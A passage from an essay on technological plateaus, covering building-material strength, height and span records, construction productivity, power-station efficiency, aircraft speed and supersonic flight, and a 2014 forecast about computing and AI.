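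But code revisions also let designers use more of a material's strength, and a graph of material strength doesn't show these gains. The 1916 rules allowed them to load the concrete in a beam to 32.5% of its crushing strength. By 1941 the limit was 45%, a 38% gain in usable strength from the same concrete. Later codes reduced the safety margins on loads. For a floor that weighs as much as the load it carries, the 2002 code requires about 15% less bending strength than the 1963 code did.

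### Stronger materials that most builders ignore

While ordinary practice changed slowly, the best available materials kept improving. Ultra-high-performance concrete contains very little water. Fine powders fill the gaps between its grains, and short steel fibres hold cracks together. It typically withstands 120 to 200 MPa, about five times as much as ordinary concrete. Engineers used an early form of it for a footbridge in Sherbrooke, Canada, in 1997. It costs many times as much per cubic metre as ordinary concrete, so engineers mostly use it for thin bridge decks, joints and repairs.

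Carbon fibre has advanced further. The Japanese manufacturer Toray sold a fibre with a tensile strength of about 3,500 MPa in the early 1970s and announced one of 8,000 MPa in 2023. Aircraft makers pay for such fibres because each kilogram saved cuts an aircraft's fuel use for decades. A building doesn't move, so its owner gains much less from a lighter frame.

A composite of carbon fibre and resin might have a modulus of 140 GPa and a fifth of the density of steel, so a kilogram of it would provide about three and a half times as much stiffness as a kilogram of steel. If it costs 20 times as much per kilogram, each unit of stiffness costs nearly six times as much. Builders do use carbon fibre to strengthen old concrete, where a thin sheet can replace a heavy steel plate. Other metallurgists worked on alloys that stay strong when hot, which matter to power stations and jet engines but hardly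 at all to buildings.

### The height and span records

AI Impacts finds one plateau in the record for structure height since 1950, which began in 1963 and lasted 46 years. It also finds one in the record for bridge span since 1900, which began in 1937 and lasted 45 years. AI Impacts identified both plateaus by eye, so small gains within them do not count as progress.

The height record for structures has stalled for far longer. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that Egyptian builders raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nobody beat the tallest pyramid by more than 20% until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

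A television mast in North Dakota set the height record in 1963, at 629 metres. Broadcasters built tall masts because their signals travelled roughly in straight lines, so a higher aerial reached more homes. In 1965 American regulators adopted a presumption against masts above 610 metres, which they considered a danger to aircraft. Poland completed a 646-metre mast in 1974, only 3% taller than the one in North Dakota, and it collapsed in 1991. By then cable and satellite television had weakened the reason to build higher.

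The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, built for a different purpose than the old masts, ended the plateau when it passed them during construction in 2008. It opened in 2010 at 828 metres, which is still the record. The developer also owned much of the surrounding district, so a famous tower could pay for itself partly through the value of the land around it. Three wings brace the tower's central core, and its builders pumped concrete of up to 80 MPa to a height of about 600 metres. A forecast made in 2000 that treated the mast record as a ceiling would have been 22% too low within a decade. The Jeddah Tower, now under construction in Saudi Arabia, is planned to exceed 1,000 metres.

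The record for bridge span, the distance between neighbouring supports, stalled after an unusually fast advance. The George Washington Bridge in New York raised it from 564 to 1,067 metres in 1931. Grace considers that span the only one clearly out of line with the earlier trend, and points out that the bridge's engineers used a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck. San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge raised the record to 1,280 metres in 1937.

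Engineers then made bridge decks too thin. In 1940 wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State four months after it opened, and designers went back to deeper, heavier decks. In 1964 the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York added only 18 metres to the record span. British engineers developed a hollow deck shaped to let the wind flow past, and used it in 1981 for the Humber Bridge, which spans 1,410 metres. The new deck removed one obstacle to longer spans, but a new record also required a government that wanted to cross water wide enough to need one.

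Japan's Akashi Kaikyō Bridge then raised the record to 1,991 metres in 1998. Its cables use wire of about 1,800 MPa, compared with about 1,500 in the Golden Gate Bridge. Turkey's 1915 Çanakkale Bridge has held the record since it opened in 2022, with a span of 2,023 metres. That is a gain of less than 2% in 24 years, so the record has arguably been on a second plateau since 1998. Chinese engineers are building a bridge over the Yangtze with a planned span of 2,300 metres.

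The strength of steel did not cause either pause. A cable of 1,800 MPa wire, sagging by a tenth of its span and loaded to 45% of its breaking strength, could span nearly eight kilometres if it carried only its own weight. The deck and traffic reduce that considerably, but existing bridges are still well short of what the material would allow.

### Construction productivity

Construction could also progress by building more with the same labour, but American builders have apparently failed to do so. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) finds that value added per construction worker, adjusted for prices, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, it had grown faster than in the rest of the economy. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, estimates that labour productivity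 in construction was about the same in 2023 as in 1948, while labour productivity in the whole economy had more than tripled.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson report that construction productivity grew an average of 0.4% a year across 29 countries from 1996 to 2019, compared with 1.6% for those countries' economies as a whole. Construction productivity fell in 16 of the 29. American construction firms did not lack equipment, as their capital grew slightly faster than that of the whole economy.

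The main dispute concerns prices. To measure real output, statisticians divide what customers spend on construction by an index of construction prices. If the index rises too fast, perhaps because it misses improvements in quality, real output appears too low. From 1950 to 1969 the construction index rose at almost the same rate as the general price index. Since 1970 it has risen by 5.47% a year, compared with 3.37% for the general index. Over 50 years that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7, enough to turn a 40% fall in productivity into a rise of about 60%.

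This does not show that the construction index is wrong, since builders who became less efficient would also have to charge more. Goolsbee and Syverson find that materials, wages and profit margins explain very little of the rise in prices. Earlier studies by Leo Sveikauskas and colleagues built better price indices for parts of the industry. They found smaller declines in productivity, and modest growth in some parts.

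Measuring productivity by the number of houses built per employee avoids the price index. Builders completed 2.63 single-family houses per employee per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But houses became larger, so floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the growth rate of labour productivity in the whole economy.

Floor area still leaves out improvements in insulation, wiring and safety. To close the gap, each square metre of new house would have had to become about 56% better over those 30 years without needing more labour. Quality surely improved, but an improvement that large seems unlikely. The evidence for weak growth in housebuilding is therefore strong, but the 40% fall for the whole industry is much less certain.

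Better materials would probably not have prevented the slowdown. Construction productivity grew in the 1950s and 1960s, although the minimum strength of ordinary steel rose by only 9%, and it did not recover when stronger beams became standard around 2000. Goolsbee and Syverson point to a weakness in how the industry allocates work. In most industries, more productive firms and regions gain market share, but American states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of construction, and if anything lost some.

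## The efficiency of steam power stations

A steam power station burns fuel to boil water, sends the steam through a turbine that drives a generator, and cools the used steam back into water. Its thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that leaves the station as electricity. In the United States, thermal efficiency rose more than tenfold in 80 years and then stopped rising, so it illustrates fast progress followed by a stall much better than the strength of steel does. The stall also had economic consequences. In *Forward into the Past*, Gordon (1992) names electric utilities, construction and mining as the three American industries whose productivity growth slowed most.

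### From 2.5% to 40%

Thomas Edison's first power station, which opened in New York in 1882, used piston engines and turned 2.5% of its fuel's energy into electricity, according to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. Steam turbines replaced piston engines early in the twentieth century. New alloys then let manufacturers use hotter steam at higher pressure. By the 1960s, the best plants were about 40% efficient and the average plant about 33%.

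McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, estimate that the real cost of electricity from coal fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, and that better efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall. After that, the average efficiency of American coal plants stayed between 32% and 34% until their data end in 2006.

Progress had paused before. AI Impacts finds three pauses in a series for 1920–1970 compiled by the technology scholar Devendra Sahal. Two lasted five years, beginning in 1933 and 1943, and the third began in 1960 and lasted until the series ended. The first two coincided with the Depression and the Second World War, when American utilities added few new plants. Gordon puts average efficiency at only 22% in 1947, so a forecaster who mistook the wartime pause for a ceiling would have set that ceiling a third below the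 level of the late 1950s.

New plants kept improving for a few years after the average levelled off, and then got worse. Gordon's data give the heat that new coal plants used per kilowatt-hour in their first full year, which converts directly into efficiency. Utilisation is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.

| Coal plants new in | Efficiency | Utilisation |
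|---|---|---|
| 1948–1952 | 27.7% | 66.8% |
| 1953–1957 | 32.8% | 56.1% |
| 1958–1962 | 34.5% | 66.9% |
| 1963–1967 | 35.9% | 63.7% |
| 1968–1972 | 34.5% | 47.4% |
| 1973–1977 | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| 1978–1982 | 32.5% | 48.4% |
| 1983–1986 | 32.2% | 41.5% |

Part of the decline comes from how utilities ran the plants, since a plant that often idles or restarts wastes fuel. Gordon's estimate of this effect, which covers coal plants of all ages, would explain slightly more than half of the decline after 1967. The rest suggests that the plants themselves had become less efficient.

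### The Carnot limit

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that every engine that turns heat into work has a maximum efficiency. In modern notation it is

η = 1 − Tc/Th

Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and Tc the temperature at which it gives off waste heat, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The formula follows from the law that total entropy, a measure of disorder, never falls. When an engine draws heat Q from a source at temperature Th, the source loses Q/Th of entropy. The engine must add at least that much entropy to its surroundings, so it must release at least Q × Tc/Th as waste heat, and only the rest can become work.

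With steam at 540°C (813 K) and a condenser at 30°C (303 K), the limit on efficiency is 1 − 303/813, or about 63%. Heating the steam to 600°C raises the limit to about 65%. Cooling the condenser to 10°C would help just as much, but the temperature of the local river, sea or air determines how cold a condenser can get.

Steam plants cannot reach even 63%, because water takes in much of its heat while warming up and boiling, at temperatures far below 540°C. McNerney and colleagues put the limit for a typical modern steam cycle at about 46%. A Carnot engine with the same 30°C condenser would be equally efficient if it took in all its heat at 288°C.

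Losses in the boiler, turbine, generator and pumps reduce the result by another 30%, to 32%, which is close to the average for American plants. Better components could not have raised this figure much. The turbine already delivered 92% of what a perfect one would, so perfecting it would have added less than three percentage points.

### Why hotter steam did not pay

If a plant's actual efficiency rises in proportion to its Carnot limit, raising the steam temperature from 540°C to 600°C saves about 4% of the fuel. But hot steel under a constant load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, and it stretches much faster as the temperature rises. The cheaper steels of the 1950s lost too much strength above roughly 565°C, so hotter plants needed stainless steels rich in chromium and nickel. These cost several times as much. They also expand more and conduct heat poorly, so thick parts can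 crack as a plant heats up and cools down. Gordon reports that a temperature increase of 100°F (56°C) between typical units of the 1950s and 1960s also made corrosion fifty times as severe.

A 4% fuel saving does not pay for much of this. Suppose fuel makes up 55% of the cost of electricity and construction 35%, both within the range McNerney and colleagues give for most of the industry's history. The saving then cuts total cost by 2.2%. A plant that costs 6% more to build, or that breakdowns keep idle for an extra 6% of its running time, loses roughly the whole benefit.

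Each further gain in efficiency also saves less fuel. A plant with an efficiency of 2.5% burns 40 kilowatt-hours of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, and doubling its efficiency saves 20 of them. Going from 33% to 36% saves only a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. When coal is cheap, that saving may be worth less than the metal needed to achieve it.

American utilities tried much hotter steam anyway. Philo 6, an Ohio unit that entered service in 1957, used steam at 621°C and 31 megapascals, about 300 times atmospheric pressure, according to ASME's *#228 Philo 6 Steam-Electric Generating Unit*. Eddystone 1 in Pennsylvania followed in 1960. Its designers aimed for 649°C, but its operators later settled for about 610°C. Both units were supercritical, meaning their pressure was so high that water turned into steam without boiling.

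Hirsh and Sovacool write that plants with efficiencies near 40% proved highly unreliable, and that managers went back to ordering less efficient units they could trust. Supercritical units made up 63% of new installations in 1970–1974 but only 6% in 1981–1982, according to figures that Gordon cites.

### Larger units and technological stasis

Utilities had also been cutting costs by building larger units. The largest American unit had a capacity of 208 megawatts (MW) in 1929, 1,000 in 1965 and 1,300 in 1972. Larger units cost less per megawatt because a boiler's capacity grows faster than the area of metal around it. They did little to raise efficiency, which Gordon says hardly improves with size beyond 250 MW.

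Larger units also broke down more. The long blades of a large turbine are under great strain, and Gordon mentions a force of 33 tons on a seven-pound blade. From 1969 to 1980, 100 MW units were available to run 82.8% of the time, but 900 MW units only 62.6%. McNerney and colleagues use an estimate that a unit nine times as large costs about a third less per megawatt to build. Adjusting for the lower availability reduces that saving to just over a tenth, even before counting the cost of repairs and replacement power.

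In his history of the American utilities, Richard Hirsh calls this end to improvement "stasis". He argues that decades of success with one technology had left managers poorly prepared for it to stall, and that most of them did not recognise the problem or did not want to believe it. Gordon adds that manufacturers had become less cautious. Before the war they ran each new design for a while before attempting the next, but afterwards rapidly growing demand led them to plan the next advance before they had experience with the last.

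Environmental rules are another possible cause. Gordon objects that serious trouble began with equipment made in the early 1960s, but utilities responded to pollution rules mainly after the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. He accepts that the rules reduced efficiency later, since equipment that cleans exhaust gases uses some of a plant's power.

Regulated monopolies may also have had too little reason to save fuel. Hirsh and Sovacool say that state regulators gave utilities an almost certain income. But the same system existed during decades of rapid improvement, so it cannot by itself explain why the improvement stopped.

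Cheap fuel explains the stall in efficiency in the 1960s better than in the years that followed. The fuel cost of American coal power rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974, yet efficiency stayed flat. By then utilities had less reason to build plants, because growth in electricity use fell from 7% a year to about 2.4%. Unreliability was also temporary. Westinghouse turbine equipment shipped in 1965–1969 was out of service because of faults 9% of the time, measured after its first year. For equipment shipped in 1980–1984, the figure was 0.5%.

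Experience abroad also shows that the average American plant had not reached a physical limit. McNerney and colleagues note that average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising while it stood still in the United States. Nordjylland 3, a Danish coal unit that opened in 1998, reached 47% with steam at about 580°C and cold seawater for its condenser. (European figures use a definition of fuel energy that adds about two points for coal.)

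### Combined-cycle plants

The next large gain came from a different machine, the gas turbine, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive the blades directly. The exhaust is still hot enough to boil water, so a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam for a second turbine. If the gas turbine converts 43% of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam equipment converts 37% of the remaining 57%, the plant's total efficiency is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.37, or 64%.

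Gas turbines can run far hotter than steam turbines. In a boiler, heat reaches the steam through metal tubes, which must be hotter than the steam while withstanding its pressure. In a gas turbine, the fuel burns inside the gas that drives the turbine, so manufacturers can keep the blades cooler than the gas by blowing air through channels inside them and coating them with ceramic. The turbine at the Bouchain plant in France runs at temperatures close to the melting point of steel, according to *GE Turbine Powers French Plant That Guinness Calls ‘World’s Most Efficient’*. At 1,400°C, with waste heat released at 30°C, the Carnot limit is 82%.

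*Comparative Study on Energy R&D Performance*, an MIT study, finds that commercial aviation and the market for peak power sustained research on gas turbines until they suited a larger market. Aircraft needed light, powerful engines, while utilities wanted machines that could start quickly when demand peaked, even if they wasted fuel. From 1978 to 1987, a federal law held back combined-cycle plants in the United States by restricting the use of natural gas in new power stations. Another 1978 law helped these plants indirectly by opening electricity generation to companies other than the established utilities.

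By the early 1990s the best combined-cycle plants had passed 50%. In May 2011 a Siemens plant at Irsching in Bavaria reached 60.75%, compared with 58.5% for the previous generation of the turbine, according to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011). In 2016 the Bouchain plant set a record of 62.22%, according to GE, which made its turbine. Keadby 2 in Lincolnshire, England, now holds the Guinness World Record, at 64.18%, verified in May 2024. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that engineers adjusted the test results to standard weather conditions and outside companies evaluated them.

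The record has therefore risen by 3.4 percentage points in 13 years, or about one point every four years. That is faster than the pace GE described in 2016, when it said a gain of 1% usually took ten years of development. Part of the delay is construction time. Kelsall notes in *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency* that work on Keadby 2 began in August 2018 and the builders handed it over in March 2023.

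Gas-turbine makers usually leave the heat held by water vapour in the exhaust out of the fuel's energy, while American utility statistics include it. By the American definition, 64% becomes about 58%, still far above the 40% of the best steam plants of the 1960s. Ordinary plants have improved too. American combined-cycle plants, which now supply some of the extra electricity that AI data centres use, average about 45% by the same definition.

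### Three kinds of limit

Engineers in 1960 could have given several answers when asked how efficient a power station could become. The table shows these answers for a plant with steam at 540°C and a condenser at 30°C.

| Kind of limit | Efficiency | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: the Carnot limit at these temperatures | 63% | Hotter steam or a colder condenser |
| Limit of one design: the steam cycle with perfect components | About 46% | A different cycle |
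| Limit set by cost: what American utilities chose to build | 33% on average, 40% at best | Dearer fuel, cheaper alloys or more reliable plants |

American steam plants stopped improving when further gains in efficiency were no longer worth the cost, well before they reached the limit of the design. Danish and Japanese utilities paid more for fuel, so they found it worthwhile to push the same basic design further. Combined-cycle plants then exceeded the design's limit. A 1960 forecast that steam plants would stay below 48%, the theoretical limit that Gordon gives, would have been right about nearly all of them for decades, but the same forecast for power stations in general would have failed within about 30 years.

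The Carnot formula applies to every heat engine, but the figure of 63% depends on a steam temperature that engineers chose. Coal burns at around 2,000°C, and an engine that took in all its heat at that temperature would have a limit of about 87%.

Fuel cells are not heat engines. They turn a fuel's chemical energy directly into electricity, so the Carnot formula does not apply to them. The German company Reverion, which builds small plants around fuel cells, claims an electrical efficiency of 74.2%, according to *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025). Reverion calls this a record for thermal power plants, but its plant is a different kind of machine from Keadby 2, and the company has yet to show that it can compete on cost and at a similar scale.

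## The speed of aircraft

The official air speed record rose about eightyfold between 1906 and 1965, but has risen only 6% since. The cruising speed of airliners levelled off around 1960. Supersonic airliners carried passengers for 27 years, but they cost too much to replace slower ones. Power stations, by contrast, got past their plateau when gas turbines offered a cheaper way to make electricity.

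### The speed record

The Wright brothers' first flight, in 1903, had a ground speed of only 11 km/h because they flew into a strong wind. Official records begin in 1906, and the table lists a selection of them.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston and propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston and propeller | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston and propeller | 429 |
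| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston and propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1961 | McDonnell F-4 Phantom | Turbojet with afterburner | 2,585 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet, partly acting as a ramjet | 3,331 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet, partly acting as a ramjet | 3,530 |

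On average the speed record doubled every nine years until 1965, but progress differed by type of engine. Propeller aircraft were already close to their limit in 1939, when the record had risen only 6% in five years. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft because they circle as well as move forward. If a propeller 3 metres across turns 1,400 times a minute, its tips circle at 220 metres per second. On an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second (900 km/h), the tips' total speed is √(220² + 250²), or 333 metres per second, which is close to the speed of sound at sea level. Shock waves then form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. By 1989 the record for piston-engined aircraft had reached only 850 km/h, 13% above the 1939 figure.

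A turbojet is a gas turbine that drives the aircraft forward by expelling hot gas, so it needs no propeller. Afterburners, which burn more fuel in the exhaust, raised the speed record further. When the SR-71 flew at high speed, ducts carried some of the air around the core of each engine and into the afterburner. The engine then worked partly as a ramjet, which uses its forward motion to compress air.

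The SR-71 set its speed record of Mach 3.3, or 3.3 times the local speed of sound, on 28 July 1976. The record still stood 40 years later, according to *Eldon Joersz* (2016), published by the FAI, the international federation that certifies aviation records. The FAI's archive entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists the record as retired because of a rule change, which closed the category. Nobody is known to have flown faster since in a crewed aircraft with an air-breathing engine.

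Astral Codex Ten puts the limit of ramjets at about 3,500 km/h, but other aircraft have flown faster. The crewed X-15, a rocket plane that carried its own oxygen, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. NASA's uncrewed X-43A, which used a more advanced kind of ramjet, flew at nearly Mach 10 for about ten seconds in 2004. Air forces stopped paying for more speed because ballistic missiles could deliver bombs faster than any aircraft, and satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot. The F-35, a current American fighter, reaches about Mach 1.6.

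Airliners followed a similar path at lower speeds. *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, gives 170 km/h for a Junkers airliner of the 1920s, 333 for the DC-3 of the 1930s, 480 for the Stratocruiser of the 1940s and nearly 1,000 for the Boeing 707 of the 1950s. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about 900. Airlines often flew the 707 below its maximum speed to save fuel, so cruising speed has hardly changed in more than 60 years.

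### Drag, fuel and heat

The drag on an aircraft is

D = ½ρV²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C a coefficient that depends on shape and Mach number. At ordinary speeds C is nearly constant. But air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so at about Mach 0.8 some of it is already supersonic. Shock waves form there and C climbs steeply. Swept-back wings delay the climb until about Mach 0.85, which is where long-haul airliners cruise.

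Beyond Mach 1, C falls again but stays well above its subsonic value. Engineers summarise the result as the ratio of lift to drag, which was about 17 for a Boeing 747 and about 7 for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, at Mach 2. Since lift must equal weight, Concorde needed roughly 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne. Its engines partly offset this by turning about 40% of the fuel's energy into useful work, compared with perhaps 30% for the 747's engines in the 1970s. Concorde therefore burned about 1.8 times as much fuel per tonne of aircraft per kilometre. It also weighed about twice as much per passenger at take-off, so it burned around 3.6 times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre.

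Fast flight also heats the aircraft. Air brought to rest against its nose reaches a temperature of

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M the Mach number. At high altitude T is about 217 K (−56°C). The nose of an airliner at Mach 0.85 stays at about −25°C, but at Mach 2.02 the temperature is 121°C and at Mach 3.3 it is about 417°C. Aluminium alloys weaken over years of service at much above 120°C, so Concorde's designers stopped at about Mach 2. Boeing planned a Mach 2.7 airliner, the 2707, which would have needed titanium, a far more expensive metal. The SR-71 was mostly titanium, and even so its pilots had to keep the air entering the compressor below 427°C.

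While the costs rose, each increase in speed saved less time. On the flight of about 5,550 km from New York to London, doubling an airliner's speed from 450 to 900 km/h saves about six hours, doubling it again saves three, and a third doubling saves an hour and a half. The time spent travelling to the airport stays the same.

### Sonic booms and the ban

A supersonic aircraft also makes a sonic boom that people on the ground hear along its whole supersonic route. The aircraft flies faster than the pressure waves it creates, so they merge into a cone-shaped shock wave that trails behind it. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* cites a 1970 estimate that the cone swept a strip of ground 40 to 60 miles wide. At a width of 50 miles, one supersonic flight across the United States would have exposed an area larger than Italy to the boom.

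In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how people would react to sonic booms by flying supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months, making eight booms a day. The FAA received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage. It took comfort from a survey at the end of the trial in which 73% of residents said they could live with the booms indefinitely. But residents were not getting used to the noise. That share had been 91% early in the trial, and the share who were more than a little annoyed had risen from 37% to 56%.

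Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Campaigners had objected to its sonic booms, economists doubted that it would pay for itself, and scientists warned that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to prevent booms, but it banned supersonic speed itself because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms at the time.

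The ban took away potentially lucrative routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but it is only part of the explanation. Congress abandoned the American project before the ban, although it knew that one was likely. The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, fly over land, but it made only 55 scheduled passenger flights before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978. The Tu-144 was unreliable and noisy, so its failure does not show how a good aircraft would have done without a ban. Concorde is better evidence because it worked well and was allowed to fly supersonically over the ocean.

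### Concorde's economics

In 1962 Britain and France expected to spend £150–170 million developing Concorde. By 1976 they had spent more than £1 billion. British prices roughly tripled over those years, so the real cost was at least double the estimate.

Sixteen airlines once held options on 74 Concordes. Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs in January 1973, and only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, took the aircraft, seven each. Development cost £1.1 billion, or £79 million for each of those 14 airliners, more than three times the 1977 sale price of about £23 million. Spread over 200 aircraft, it would have been £5.5 million each. The British and French governments wrote off most of the development cost.

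The rising price of fuel made matters worse. Concorde could carry about 95 tonnes of fuel for 100 passengers. If it burned 600 kilograms more per passenger than a 747 on an Atlantic crossing, the extra fuel would have cost about $24 per passenger in 1972, when American airlines paid about 12 cents a gallon. At the 1981 price of about a dollar, it would have cost nearly $200.

Concorde could still cover its running costs if passengers paid enough. British Airways bought its fleet from the government in 1984 for a share of profits plus £16.5 million, which was less than the price of one new aircraft, and made an operating profit for years afterwards. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. If a business-class return cost $5,000, a Concorde passenger paid about $430 for each hour saved. Enough people would pay this to fill a few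 flights a day across the Atlantic, but not to support a new generation of aircraft. Concorde's range of about 7,000 km also ruled out non-stop flights across the Pacific, where it would have saved the most time. British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, after a crash in 2000 that killed 113 people and a slump in air travel.

### Improvements at the same speed

Airliners became more fuel-efficient while their speed stalled. An engine wastes less energy if it pushes a large mass of air gently than if it pushes a small mass hard. The share of its power that moves the aircraft is 2/(1 + u/V), where u is the speed of the exhaust and V is the speed of flight. If the exhaust moves at twice the speed of flight, the share is 67%, and at 1.3 times it is 87%. Manufacturers therefore put ever larger fans at the front of their engines. Larger fans, lighter structures and better wings helped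 cut the fuel that new airliners burn per passenger-kilometre by about 45% between 1968 and 2014. Large fans create too much drag for supersonic flight, so supersonic engines fell further behind in efficiency.

In 2001, Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly 15–20% faster than others. The airlines preferred saving fuel to flying faster, and Boeing dropped the design in 2002. It used much of the technology in the 787, which flies at the usual speed and burns about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it replaced.

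Range grew as well. Pan Am's first 707 service from New York to Paris, in 1958, had to refuel in Newfoundland, and Singapore Airlines now flies 15,300 km to New York nonstop. Removing a 90-minute stop from a 12-hour journey saves as much time as flying 14% faster. American fares per mile have also roughly halved in real terms since 1980, although deregulation and fuller aircraft account for part of that.

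The greatest gain was in safety. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded an airliner in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk halved about every nine years, so safety improved as fast as the speed record had before 1965.

### Supersonic flight in 2026

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that the deadline was 3 December 2025 and that the FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, airlines could fly faster than sound over land if the pressure change at ground level never exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 18 times that limit, based on Popular Science's figure.

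Operators would meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air at 11 km and at about 340 near the ground. A shock wave bends upwards as it descends into warmer air, and if the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound at the ground, the wave turns back before reaching the ground. The top speed for this technique in still air is therefore about 1,225 km/h, or Mach 1.15 at 11 km. An airliner at that speed would be about a third faster than today's and would save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles.

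The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1. It plans an airliner called Overture that would carry 60 to 80 people at Mach 1.7, or about 1,770 km/h, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). The proposed rule would limit Overture to roughly 70% of that speed over land.

NASA is trying to make the boom quieter instead. Its X-59 has a long, thin shape that keeps the shock waves from merging. The plane flew at about Mach 1.1 on 5 June 2026 (Wall, *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*, 2026). A week later it reached its planned mission speed of Mach 1.4 and altitude of 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'*, 2026). By the end of September it had flown at Mach 1.53, but NASA had yet to measure its noise properly (El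 Cronista, *NASA's experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound*, 2026). The proposed rule would not help airliners of this type if their quieter booms still exceeded the limit, and the FAA does not expect an international standard for such aircraft until 2031.

The FAA also promised a second rule, on noise at take-off and landing, before the end of 2026. FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target for completing both rules. By late November 2026 the agency had apparently neither completed the first rule nor proposed the second. A bill that would require the agency to allow flights whose booms do not reach the ground was waiting for the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

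Boom has not yet solved the economic problem. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine makers declined to join, so the company is developing its own engine. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026 and hopes to test a complete engine in mid-2027. Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, but its chief executive concedes that the aircraft may miss its 2029 target by a year or two.

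To help pay for the airliner, Boom intends to sell the same engine core in 42-megawatt generators for AI data centres, which cannot get enough gas turbines. Its first customer ordered 29 for $1.25 billion, but New Atlas reports that the deal collapsed in September.

### Cegłowski's forecast for computing

In his 2014 talk, Cegłowski used aviation to predict the future of computing. He imagined a Boeing engineer of 1965 who had seen airliners go from 170 to nearly 1,000 km/h in his lifetime and expected routine supersonic travel by 2014. That did not happen because each increase in speed cost more than the last, fast aircraft had side effects such as sonic booms, and few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six, so existing aircraft were good enough.

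He thought all three applied to computers. Chipmakers had stopped raising clock speeds around 2005 because the chips ran too hot. Putting everything online caused social harm. And people were happily moving from desktops to weaker laptops and phones, which were fast enough for taking pictures and browsing. He said Intel could probably build a 20-gigahertz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but neither would. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

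Much of this has held up. Most people still use the web through browsers and phone apps that a user from 2014 would recognise. Worldwide smartphone sales peaked in 2016, partly because owners kept their phones for longer, as you would expect once phones were good enough. Desktop clock speeds have risen only modestly.

He was wrong that the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people did not need it. Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips rose from about $0.3 billion in the financial year of his talk to $115 billion ten years later, mostly because companies wanted to train and run AI models. These models improved with more computation, so their developers could use computers a thousand times as powerful, even though households had little use for them. Aviation has not found a comparable new use for speed, and the old military uses declined.

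He also misjudged AI. He said serious researchers considered progress slow and linear, and cited a simulated worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art. A program beat one of the world's best Go players 18 months later, and the time horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured has grown exponentially since 2019.

His general argument holds in a narrower form. Progress can stop for lack of demand before it reaches physical limits, but a forecaster who relies on this must rule out uses nobody has thought of yet. Aviation and computing looked alike in 2014 because the new use for computing was still small. By 2026, a company building a supersonic airliner was seeking money for it from data centres.

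### Brooks's comparison with early flight

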